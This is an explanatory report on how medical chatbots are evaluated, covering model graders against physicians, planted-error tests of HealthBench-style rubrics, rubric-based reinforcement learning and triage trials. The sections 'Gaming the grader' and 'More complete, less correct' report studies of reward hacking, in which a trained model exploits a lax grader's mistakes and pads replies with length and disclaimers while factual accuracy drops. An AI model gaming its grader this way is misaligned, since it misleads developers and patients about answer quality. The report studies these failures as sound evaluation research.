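On LiveMedBench, GPT-4.1 graded worse than a physician, with a macro F1 of 0.76 against 0.89. Physicians may find it easier to agree on the criteria there, because a language model writes them from advice that a verified physician gave in the original discussion. A criterion could, for example, require the reply to name norovirus as the likely cause. When physicians rarely disagree about a verdict, a model grader's errors are easier to see. GPT-4.1 may therefore have appeared equal to physicians on HealthBench partly because the physicians there were inconsistent. The LiveMedBench comparison used only two physicians and 292 criteria.

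Yan and colleagues also compared rubric grading with a model's single overall judgement of each reply. The rubric scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with only 0.26 for the overall judgements, partly because the model scored poor replies too high. With 50 cases, the 95% intervals are about 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even at a correlation of 0.54, the rubric scores account for less than a third of the variation in the physicians' scores.

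MedHELM's figures are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies instead of differences between raters. The panel's 0.47 is slightly higher than the clinicians' 0.43, but both are low, and the clinicians it outperformed were not consistent themselves. A panel also has an advantage over one clinician because combining several ratings reduces noise.

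### Agreement among models

Making models agree with each other costs developers much less than collecting physicians' verdicts. Han and Kim tested whether it also makes the models agree more with people. They had five models from three companies apply a rubric, found the parts on which the models disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those parts more clearly without using any human verdicts.

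On news summaries, the method raised the models' agreement with one another from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several graders. Rewriting randomly chosen parts of the rubric produced almost none of this gain. But the models' ratings came no closer to those of experts who had rated the same summaries, with a change in correlation of −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

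The criterion in the son's rubric about seeing a doctor the same day shows how this can happen. Models might disagree on whether "the next day or so" is soon enough. If an editor added that any appointment within 48 hours counts, the models would agree, but they would all be wrong if the physician who wrote the criterion meant the same day. The disagreement shows where the wording is ambiguous but not what the physician meant, which Han and Kim suggest asking people to settle.

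On HealthBench, rewriting the criteria did not detectably raise even the agreement among models. Macro F1 against physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The team rewrote only 5 of the 34 consensus criteria, and these applied to 15% of the cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

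A model can also reach the same verdict as a physician for a different reason. DeLucia and colleagues had three models judge whether replies to medical questions were complete, meaning that they left out nothing a patient needed to make a safe decision. A clinician and a model both judged that a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy was incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it didn't warn about weights falling on the abdomen, while the model's was that it didn't list the symptoms that should make a woman stop or the conditions, such as preeclampsia, that rule out lifting.

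When the model and the clinician both judged a reply incomplete, the model fully identified the clinician's concern in only 24.6% of cases. Their concerns overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. A developer who used the model's explanation to improve the reply about weights would make it longer without adding the warning the clinician wanted.

The verdicts were not much better. DeLucia and colleagues measured how well the models' scores separated complete replies from incomplete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

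This study also relies partly on model graders. Clinicians marked the omissions directly in one of its two datasets, but in the other, from HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts are GPT-4.1's decisions on physicians' criteria. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, also judged whether the reasons matched. The 24.6% is therefore a rough figure. The finding of poor separation is better supported, because separation was even worse (0.49 to 0.56) in the dataset that clinicians marked themselves.

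These models mostly worked from general scales or from checklists that a model had written, whereas HealthBench gives its grader a physician's criteria. The result is stronger evidence against using a model to decide what a reply should contain than against using one to check for items that a physician has listed. The weak results for overall judgements on LiveMedBench support the same distinction. A model given the criterion "says that loss of vision, even brief, needs emergency care at once" only has to find that advice in the reply, without having to identify the mother's eyes as the most important thing to ask about.

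### Random error and shared bias

A model grader's random mistakes largely cancel out over many conversations, as physicians' do, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose that a grader gives the wrong verdict on 10% of criteria, at random, and is too harsh as often as it is too lenient. If a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, the typical error in one reply's score is about 10 percentage points. Averaged over 5,000 conversations, it shrinks to

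10 / √5,000 ≈ 0.14 points.

If the grader still makes mistakes on 10% of criteria, but always by being too harsh, the average score falls by 10 points, and grading more conversations will not correct the error.

All nine configurations in the Japanese test had this kind of bias. They scored replies lower than the physicians' reference did, by 4.6 points for one version of Qwen3.8-27B and up to 21.9 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging all nine would have given scores about 13 points too low, because a panel removes the errors that differ between its members but keeps those they share.

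Some shared errors come from the wording of a criterion. One HealthBench consensus criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on an invented reply made up entirely of unnecessary questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also marked it as met. Such a mistake can recur wherever the criterion is used, and it rewards models that ask unnecessary questions.

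A grader that is equally harsh to everyone has little effect on a ranking, as Flathers and colleagues showed by comparing three graders. Harshness matters more when a score is compared with something outside the ranking, such as a fixed threshold or a physician baseline scored by another grader.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring threshold on physicians' answers. The benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. *ClinConsensus* therefore gives a model's reply no credit for the first nine criteria it meets, and 1/21 of the full score for each one after that.

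Suppose that a reply meets 15 of 30 criteria but the grader wrongly rejects two of them. The share of criteria met falls from 50% to 43%, while the threshold score falls by a third, from 6/21 (29%) to 4/21 (19%). The team chose GPT-5.1 as the main grader partly because it marks fewer criteria as met and so gives cautious scores. But physicians set the threshold with their own grading, so models have to reach it under a stricter grader.

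Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a grader on about 52,000 physician verdicts, then tested it on replies from 11 models whose replies were not in its training data. Such training can bring a grader's strictness closer to that of physicians, but it doesn't establish which physician was right when two disagreed, and it may teach the grader any bias the physicians share.

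### Grading models from the same developer

A grader's bias can change a ranking if it favours some models over others. The most obvious such bias would be scoring models from the grader's own developer too highly. OpenAI's models grade both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI uses to compare its products with competitors'. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 grades GPT-5.2. Its second grader comes from Alibaba, which also built the benchmark and two of the models tested on it.

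A model grader may favour its own replies because it more readily recognises a criterion as met when the reply uses phrases it would have used itself. DeLucia and colleagues note that research on general chatbots has found this preference. A grader has less room to favour its own output, though, when it checks one specific criterion at a time than when it picks the better of two replies.

A grader's slight preference for its own answers could still affect close comparisons. In OpenAI's April 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 was the grader and also scored 1.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If all criteria carried equal weight, GPT-5.4 could produce that gap by deciding one extra criterion in every 90 in its own favour. It would take a far larger bias to produce a 15-point lead like the one ChatGPT for Clinicians had over the physicians.

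LiveMedBench offers a little evidence that GPT-4.1 does not strongly favour its own writing when it grades. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, took the top two places with 39.2% and 38.5%, ten points ahead of Grok 4.1. But GPT-4.1 gave its own replies only 13.8%, compared with 17.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had beaten by 13 points on HealthBench.

Before choosing a grader, Hisada and colleagues planned for the possibility that it would favor models from its own developer. Whenever the grader and a tested model come from the same developer, they also report the model's rank under a second grader from another company. The two graders they chose, from Alibaba and Google, agreed on 86% of verdicts. Any developer could easily adopt this precaution, but it would miss a bias that both graders share, such as scoring long replies too highly.

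A more direct test would have physicians grade replies from several developers' models and check whether the model grader scores its own developer's replies higher than the physicians do. If the grader and the physicians disagreed on a fifth of the criteria, the test would need about 1,800 physician verdicts on each developer's replies to detect a three-point bias, and more than 10,000 to detect a one-point bias.

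## Whether a higher rubric score means a medically better answer

Physicians and a model grader could agree on every criterion and still give full marks to a reply that contains a dangerous mistake, if no criterion covers that mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by planting errors in replies and regrading them.

### One error in an otherwise unchanged reply

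The team, based at Oxford, took replies that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 HealthBench conversations, to the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional and to 585 English cases from LiveMedBench. Each reply went through five steps:

1. Two language models decide independently which of 13 types of error could fit the reply. A wrong dose, for example, requires a reply that mentions a drug. A type goes forward only if both models choose it.
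2. Another model rewrites the reply with one such error, without seeing the rubric.
3. A program checks that the rest of the reply is intact. For a wrong dose, the rewrite may replace only about six short pieces of text.
4. A further model checks that the error is of the intended type, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and reads naturally. A reply that fails gets one more attempt.
5. The benchmark's usual grader marks both versions against the benchmark's own rubric.

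The errors include wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds (such as a blood pressure target), wrong diagnoses, drugs the patient must not take, missing steps, invented studies, and advice that is too relaxed or too urgent.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then checked whether the errors mattered. Each of 117 HealthBench pairs went to two reviewers, who concluded in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, about a child's ear infection, both reviewers caught the danger in the rewrite, which had replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin", a drug that can cause a rare but serious illness in children.

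The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69.2% of the time. They disagreed most about errors that only make a claim sound more certain. For example, one reply on hair transplants had an invented study added to support a figure that was already correct. A doctor thought this could sway the patient's decision, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing.

The 80.3% may be a little high, because every pair contained an error and the form highlighted the altered words. It also doesn't show how many of the errors a clinician would notice when reading normally. But the finding doesn't depend on a few drastic types of error. The sample had equal numbers of each type, but weighting them by how often they occur in the HealthBench experiment still gives about 79%.

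### How often the score changed

For each pair, the original reply can score higher than the altered one (a win), the same (a tie) or lower (a loss). Suppose that 100 pairs produce 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses. The paired AUROC counts each tie as half a win:

(30 + 60/2) / 100 = 0.60

The measure is 1 if the rubric always scores the original reply higher than the version with errors, and 0.5 if the errors don't affect the scores. It depends only on which reply scored higher, so a drop of one point counts as much as a drop of fifty.

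| Benchmark | Pairs | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, meaning that the error did not change the score. On HealthBench Professional, this happened with nearly nine errors in ten. One likely reason is that its rubrics average only 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample.

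Most of the losses are probably grading noise, since the only difference between the two replies is an added mistake. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same HealthBench replies again on another day, 13% of the pairs changed between win, tie and loss. Noise should produce about as many wins as losses, so subtracting the losses from the wins suggests that the error itself lowered the rubric score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs, not 31%.

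The choice of grader explains some of the failure to identify the medically better answer, but not most of it. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 0.608 as the grader, GLM 5.2 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.656.

### What a fixed criterion can catch

On the son's rubric, a reply loses no points for giving the wrong dose of ibuprofen, but it loses 8 points for saying "see a doctor this month" instead of "see a doctor today". The physician who wrote the rubric could foresee that urgency would matter, but had no reason to expect a reply to give a dose.

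The same difference appears in the HealthBench results. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which a panel of three models judged that no criterion written for that conversation dealt with the content the error changed.

| Planted error | Reviews that thought it could change care | Original scored higher | No criterion on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
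| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Drug the patient must not take | 94% | 56.7% | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 46.6% | 47% |
| Missing step | 94% | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |

Reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubric scores seldom changed in response to them. For wrong doses, the answer with the correct dose scored higher in about 20% of pairs and lower in about 12%, giving a paired AUROC of 0.541, not clearly better than chance.

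Even a relevant criterion is often too loose to catch an error. The panel counted a criterion as relevant to a wrong dose if it referred to the drug, but a reply meets "recommends prednisolone" whether it suggests 40 mg or 400 mg. Taken one at a time, the relevant criteria reached only 0.616 on wrong doses. A criterion would have to state the dose to catch the error reliably.

Longer rubrics alone don't solve the problem. When a HealthBench rubric had about 2 to 6 criteria, the original answer scored higher in 88% of the pairs that did not tie. With 16 to 31 criteria, fewer pairs tied, but the original scored higher in only 68% of the rest. Each additional criterion gives the grader another chance to score inconsistently, and most of the additional criteria are unrelated to the error.

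A separate study, *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026), fits this explanation. It tested rubric benchmarks with three simple alterations of this kind. Farrow and colleagues report that HealthBench scores changed strongly when sentences were reversed to say the opposite, but much less when irrelevant sentences were added. A reversed sentence is likely to contradict something the rubric lists, while an added sentence usually falls outside it.

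### Specific and general criteria

A physician could instead write one general criterion, such as "contains no factual errors", to cover doses, thresholds and any other facts. The grader then has to judge whether a dose is right without the rubric stating the correct one.

Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MedHallu, a set of medical research questions. They compared three kinds of rubric. The first was a general rubric of 12 criteria, which they wrote by hand and used for every question. The second kind, written by a program called OpenRubrics, was tailored to each question but stated broad principles. The third kind, written by another program called RubricHub, had about 29 criteria per question and included many specific facts.

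With the general rubric, the small model Qwen3-14B reached a paired AUROC of 0.583 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.794. With RubricHub's rubrics, Qwen3-14B reached 0.785. A weak grader with a detailed list of facts was therefore about as good as a much stronger one that had to rely on its own knowledge. (RubricHub had an advantage that few rubric writers enjoy, because the team gave it the research summary behind each correct answer.)

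Specific wording is not enough, however. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics (0.669) than with the general rubric, even though the OpenRubrics criteria were tailored to each question. The general rubric at least had a criterion for medical accuracy. When the team removed the fact-checking criteria from RubricHub's rubrics, the paired AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

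General criteria have the same weakness in HealthBench. Three graders agreed on 88% to 91% of verdicts on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, but on only 71% to 82% of verdicts on the 34 consensus criteria, which are broader and so leave more to the grader's judgment.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

One remedy is to tell the grader which kinds of error to look for. Farrow and colleagues wrote a negative criterion, worth −7 points, for each of their 13 error types and applied these criteria to the HealthBench replies. GPT-4.1 marked the matching criterion as met for 90.6% of the invented studies, 86.4% of the replies with too much urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but for only 30.8% of the wrong doses and 16.7% of the wrong thresholds, even though the criteria described those errors exactly.

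The 90.6% mostly reflected GPT-4.1's tendency to label studies as fabricated whether or not they were real. The team replaced the invented studies in 30 of the replies with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still labelled 29 of the 30 as fabricated, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". It did the same for 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. A developer who used this criterion would penalise models for citing genuine research. GPT-4.1 was no better at applying the criterion about failing to ask for information, which it marked as met for about 45% of the original replies, in which nobody had planted an error.

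Another remedy is a program that splits the reply into separate claims, searches the web for each one and has a model judge whether the results support it. The team tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs whose rubric scores had tied. The program isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It did especially well on doses and invented studies, where rubrics do badly.

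But the program also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. Some may have been real mistakes by o3, which would make the program more accurate than this figure suggests. If most were correct, a developer would learn little from a flag. A physician could find out by reading the flagged claims in a few hundred original replies. Searching a collection of medical sources instead of the open web might reduce the false alarms, but the team did not try a system that does this because it was too expensive.

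### Ranking models despite missed errors

A developer could accept these criticisms and still defend HealthBench, because it is meant to compare models over thousands of conversations, not to certify a single reply. A grader that marks every model down equally barely changes their ranking, and rubrics that miss the same share of every model's errors should still rank the model with fewer errors higher.

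The planted errors may also be harder to catch than natural ones. A model that gets a dose wrong will often make other mistakes in the same reply, and the rubric may penalise those. The experiment deliberately excluded these accompanying mistakes by keeping everything else the same.

How much the missed errors matter for a ranking depends on how large an effect the caught ones have. Suppose that one model makes a serious error in 5% of its replies and another in 10%, that rubrics respond to a fifth of these errors, and that each response costs 20 percentage points. The difference in their average scores would be

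0.05 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.2 points.

Scores vary by about 30 points from one conversation to another, so an average over 5,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A model could make half as many serious errors as its competitor and still not score noticeably higher on the full benchmark.

The defence must therefore also assume that models which cover more of what physicians list make fewer of the mistakes that physicians don't list. This is plausible when the gap in scores is large, and few people would doubt that o3, at 60%, makes fewer medical errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 16%. It is much less certain for two models a few points apart, particularly if one writes longer replies. Rubrics also seem to miss different shares of different models' errors. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in models' replies, the rubrics caught more of those in replies by OpenBioLLM-70B,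 a weaker medical model, than in o3's (0.664 against 0.608). OpenBioLLM-70B's replies were less than half as long, and the difference in length explained roughly 40% of the gap in detection, so longer replies may make errors harder for rubrics to catch.

A direct test would have physicians count the serious errors in ordinary replies from perhaps ten models, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Researchers could then compare the ranking by errors with the ranking by rubric score. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 430 replies per model, or some 4,300 for ten models. This is modest compared with the nearly 61,000 decisions that physicians made for HealthBench's meta-evaluation. The sample should include models with similar rubric scores, and pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on rubrics.

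### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Such pairs matter because training can break the link between what a rubric lists and what it leaves out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its attempts over others. With a rubric, one round works roughly like this:

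1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. A model grader decides which criteria each reply meets.
3. A formula converts these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Nobody has to write a perfect reply for the model to copy, which makes the method attractive for medicine. Three members of the *Rubrics as Rewards* team later helped to study its side effects. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

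reward = (points for good criteria met + points for bad criteria avoided) / (total of all points, ignoring minus signs).

The son's rubric has 26 positive points and 14 negative ones, for a total of 40. The reply that gave both warnings and dealt with the ibuprofen, but asked no questions, earns 21 points for what it contains and 14 for the two faults it avoids. Its reward is 35/40, or 0.88, and anything else it gets right doesn't add to that.

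Developers who have trained models with rubrics report higher HealthBench scores. Farrow and colleagues mention gains for models trained with both OpenRubrics and RubricHub, and NAVER's KMed-31B more than doubled its score on HealthBench Hard after training that included rubric rewards. Some teams train on HealthBench itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The test conversations are new to the model, but they come from the same project and share its consensus criteria. A model could therefore improve on them by learning what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for, as well as through any medicine it learns.

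### Gaming the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on about 12,500 medical prompts with RubricHub rubrics. They ran the training twice, once with a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The panel was not used in the training.

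The rewards from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end, but the panel's scores for the same replies stopped improving about halfway. At the first check, all three panel members rejected 39% of the points the model had gained since the start. By the end, all three rejected 65% of newly gained points. With the better grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The grading mistakes that the model learned to exploit fall into three groups of similar size: the grader accepts a reply that meets only one part of a two-part criterion, treats something the reply only implies as if it were stated, or accepts a reply just because it is on the right subject. For example, a careless grader might accept "get help if her vision changes" for the son's criterion about emergency care, although it doesn't say that she must go at once. The proportions were almost the same for both graders, but GPT-4o-mini made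 about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other.

HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, provided an outside check on 1,000 conversations. Training with the better grader raised the model's score from 21.4% to 31.6%. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in training, the score rose to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7% as training continued, so the damage from a bad grader was visible in the HealthBench results.

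### More complete, less correct

A second problem remained even with the better grader, and HealthBench did not detect it. The three panel models compared replies from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons produced a majority verdict on 432 of the medical test prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it did not.

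The panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Medical test prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

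Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics award points. In RubricHub, criteria for including particular content carry 90% of the weight, and criteria for making true statements or avoiding unwanted content carry only 9%. After training, the model's share of the points for inclusion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the points for truth and avoiding unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The easiest points to gain were for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, and the model's share of these rose from 26% to 60%.

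HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 76% of the weight on things to include and 22.5% on things to get right or avoid, which may be why training did less damage there. The untrained model's replies still won 407 of 718 comparisons made without the rubric, but by a much narrower margin. The overall rating fell by about a quarter of a point, although the HealthBench score rose by nearly ten percentage points.

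Longer replies account for much of the gain. Training made replies to the medical prompts almost three times as long, and replies to HealthBench about 1,400 characters longer. OpenAI's length penalty for HealthBench Professional would remove about four of the ten points gained, and the steeper penalty for HealthBench Hard would remove all ten.

The longer replies contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. On the medical prompts, the number of false claims rose slightly as replies met more of the criteria for what to include (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with meeting those criteria (−0.01). Whether the extra false claims make a reply worse depends on the reader, since a doctor can skip a wrong statement and use the extra information, while a worried son can't tell which of thirty statements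 is false.

No clinician read these replies. The panel had instructions to consider conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. That standard is reasonable, but it favours the untrained model. On LiveMedBench, a model's overall judgement of a reply also agreed with physicians less well than its rubric scores did. The evidence that factual correctness fell is therefore only suggestive. It also comes from one small and fairly old model, which the team trained only once with each grader.

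A later experiment removes some of these doubts, although its judges are still models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations on rewards that add up the points for each criterion. Their coverage of the expected content rose by 5 points, while the appropriateness of their replies fell by 28 points, to less than half of its starting value. Both changes occurred at two model sizes and in every repeated training run. Judges from two other model families then compared the replies without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two pairs out of three, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training grader measured a smaller loss, so a developer who used one grader for both training and testing would underestimate the harm.

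Developers can limit the damage by using a better grader, which cut the fall in overall quality on the medical prompts by more than half in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write replies, and calculated how likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four of their runs, two medical and two scientific, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could stop there without paying for a panel.

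*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Both methods should make it harder to exploit a particular criterion, but neither penalizes a wrong dose if no criterion mentions the dose.

For that, the reward would have to include a fact check. The web-search program from the planted-error experiments is an obvious candidate, but its false alarms would do more harm in training than in testing. A model that loses reward whenever a search fails to support a true statement would learn to leave such statements out, including some that a patient needs.

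## Trials with members of the public and tests of deployed chatbots

A rubric score describes a chatbot's reply, but whether the reply helps depends on what the reader does next. For example, a son still has to decide whether his mother should see a doctor today. Researchers can study such decisions by giving a chatbot to some people and not others, then comparing what the two groups choose.

### A trial with 1,298 people

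Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, described in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a terrible headache on a night out. Participants imagined being the patient, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what they would do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

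When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group. Chatbot users did worse than the controls on this question, although the trial is usually summarized as finding them "no better than the controls".

The choice of what to do matters more to a patient, and here the pattern is different. The models alone picked the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them in under 44.2%, about the same as the controls. Much of this shortfall therefore came from the models themselves, before any user was involved. (Dubois, in *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, a physician's essay, gives a figure of about 43% for what appears to be the same trial and attributes it to the AI, but it was the participants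 who made the choices.)

The trial assigned chatbots at random, so the result can't be due to chatbot users being sicker or less educated than the others. This makes a randomised trial much better evidence of benefit or harm than any test that looks only at replies. But the participants were not ill. Real patients can feel exactly where it hurts, which might make the conversation easier, but they may also be frightened or in a hurry, which might make it harder. The models were from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current chatbots.

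### Where the conversations went wrong

The transcripts show problems with both the participants' messages and the chatbots' replies. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out relevant details. One person with symptoms of gallstones mentioned severe stomach pains after takeaway meals but not where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Two others described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

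Participants often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but under 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. So roughly half of the drop from 95% occurred before the model mentioned the right condition, and the rest occurred afterwards. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the first half. To recover some of the second, it would also have to make clear which of several possible conditions the user should worry about. For example, a son who reads that his mother may have a strained jaw, a tooth problem, migraine or giant cell arteritis may well remember the tooth problem rather than the arteritis.

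Dubois had a similar experience when he invented a hand injury and a severe headache and asked ChatGPT about them. It listed causes but never asked his age or how the symptoms had started. Its answers improved considerably once he volunteered these facts. He was only one user with two made-up complaints, and as a physician he knew which facts to volunteer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the trial's results. They gave the models MedQA questions on the same subjects as the scenarios. On some subjects, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far above the real users' figure. The researchers concluded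 that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predict the failures they saw with people.

Failing to predict what laypeople will do is a more serious problem for simulated patients than for exams such as MedQA, because only simulated patients are meant to stand in for laypeople. Simulated patients seem to describe their symptoms too well, or to pick out the right part of the chatbot's reply too easily.

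### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the evaluation in *Nature Medicine* that February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It tested the tool's advice on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

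The team wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The 16 versions of each scenario, 960 conversations in total, varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether someone nearby played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. It also got only 35% of the non-urgent cases right, according to Dubois. Its advice could become less urgent when a relative said the pain was probably a muscle strain.

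ChatGPT Health was also supposed to show a crisis line number to users at high risk of suicide. The alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. No choice of triage scale can explain this reversal.

The exact under-triage figure, 51.6%, comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found from the released data that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just those four. Many of the others had a range of acceptable answers, such as the emergency department now or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Two of the four describe the same asthma attack, once with measurements and once without. The other two do the same for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each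 of the four had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers, and 33 of those were under-triaged.

Of the 33 under-triaged answers, 28 were about asthma. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma answers (28 of 32) and 16% of the ketoacidosis answers (5 of 32), so the average is far from the rate for either condition. Mount Sinai reports that the tool did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but those cases cannot be among the four used to calculate the headline figure.

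### The same cases with different instructions

The Mount Sinai prompts resembled an exam because ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, state its confidence and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave only the basic version of each of the 60 scenarios to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the wording and the form of the answer. The results for the four emergency scenarios were as follows.

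| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam-style instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 21% |

The 50% doesn't clearly confirm Mount Sinai's result, because the scorers placed every one of these "misses" in the 24-to-48-hour category, and much of the advice was more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two language models that assigned each reply a letter were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so "today" often became "within 24 to 48 hours".

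In a sample of contested answers, a clinician's view of the right urgency fell within the official range in only 6 of 15 cases. The clinician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, needed to go to the emergency department immediately. Some apparent model errors reflect disagreement among doctors, as with HealthBench criteria.

Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text replies gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% included a question. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in about half of its replies, and Claude Opus in 17%. As on HealthBench, the test ended before the model could use an answer.

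In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the test's format instead of the models. They have since narrowed that claim because each format produced new replies, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring. They also had no access to ChatGPT Health.

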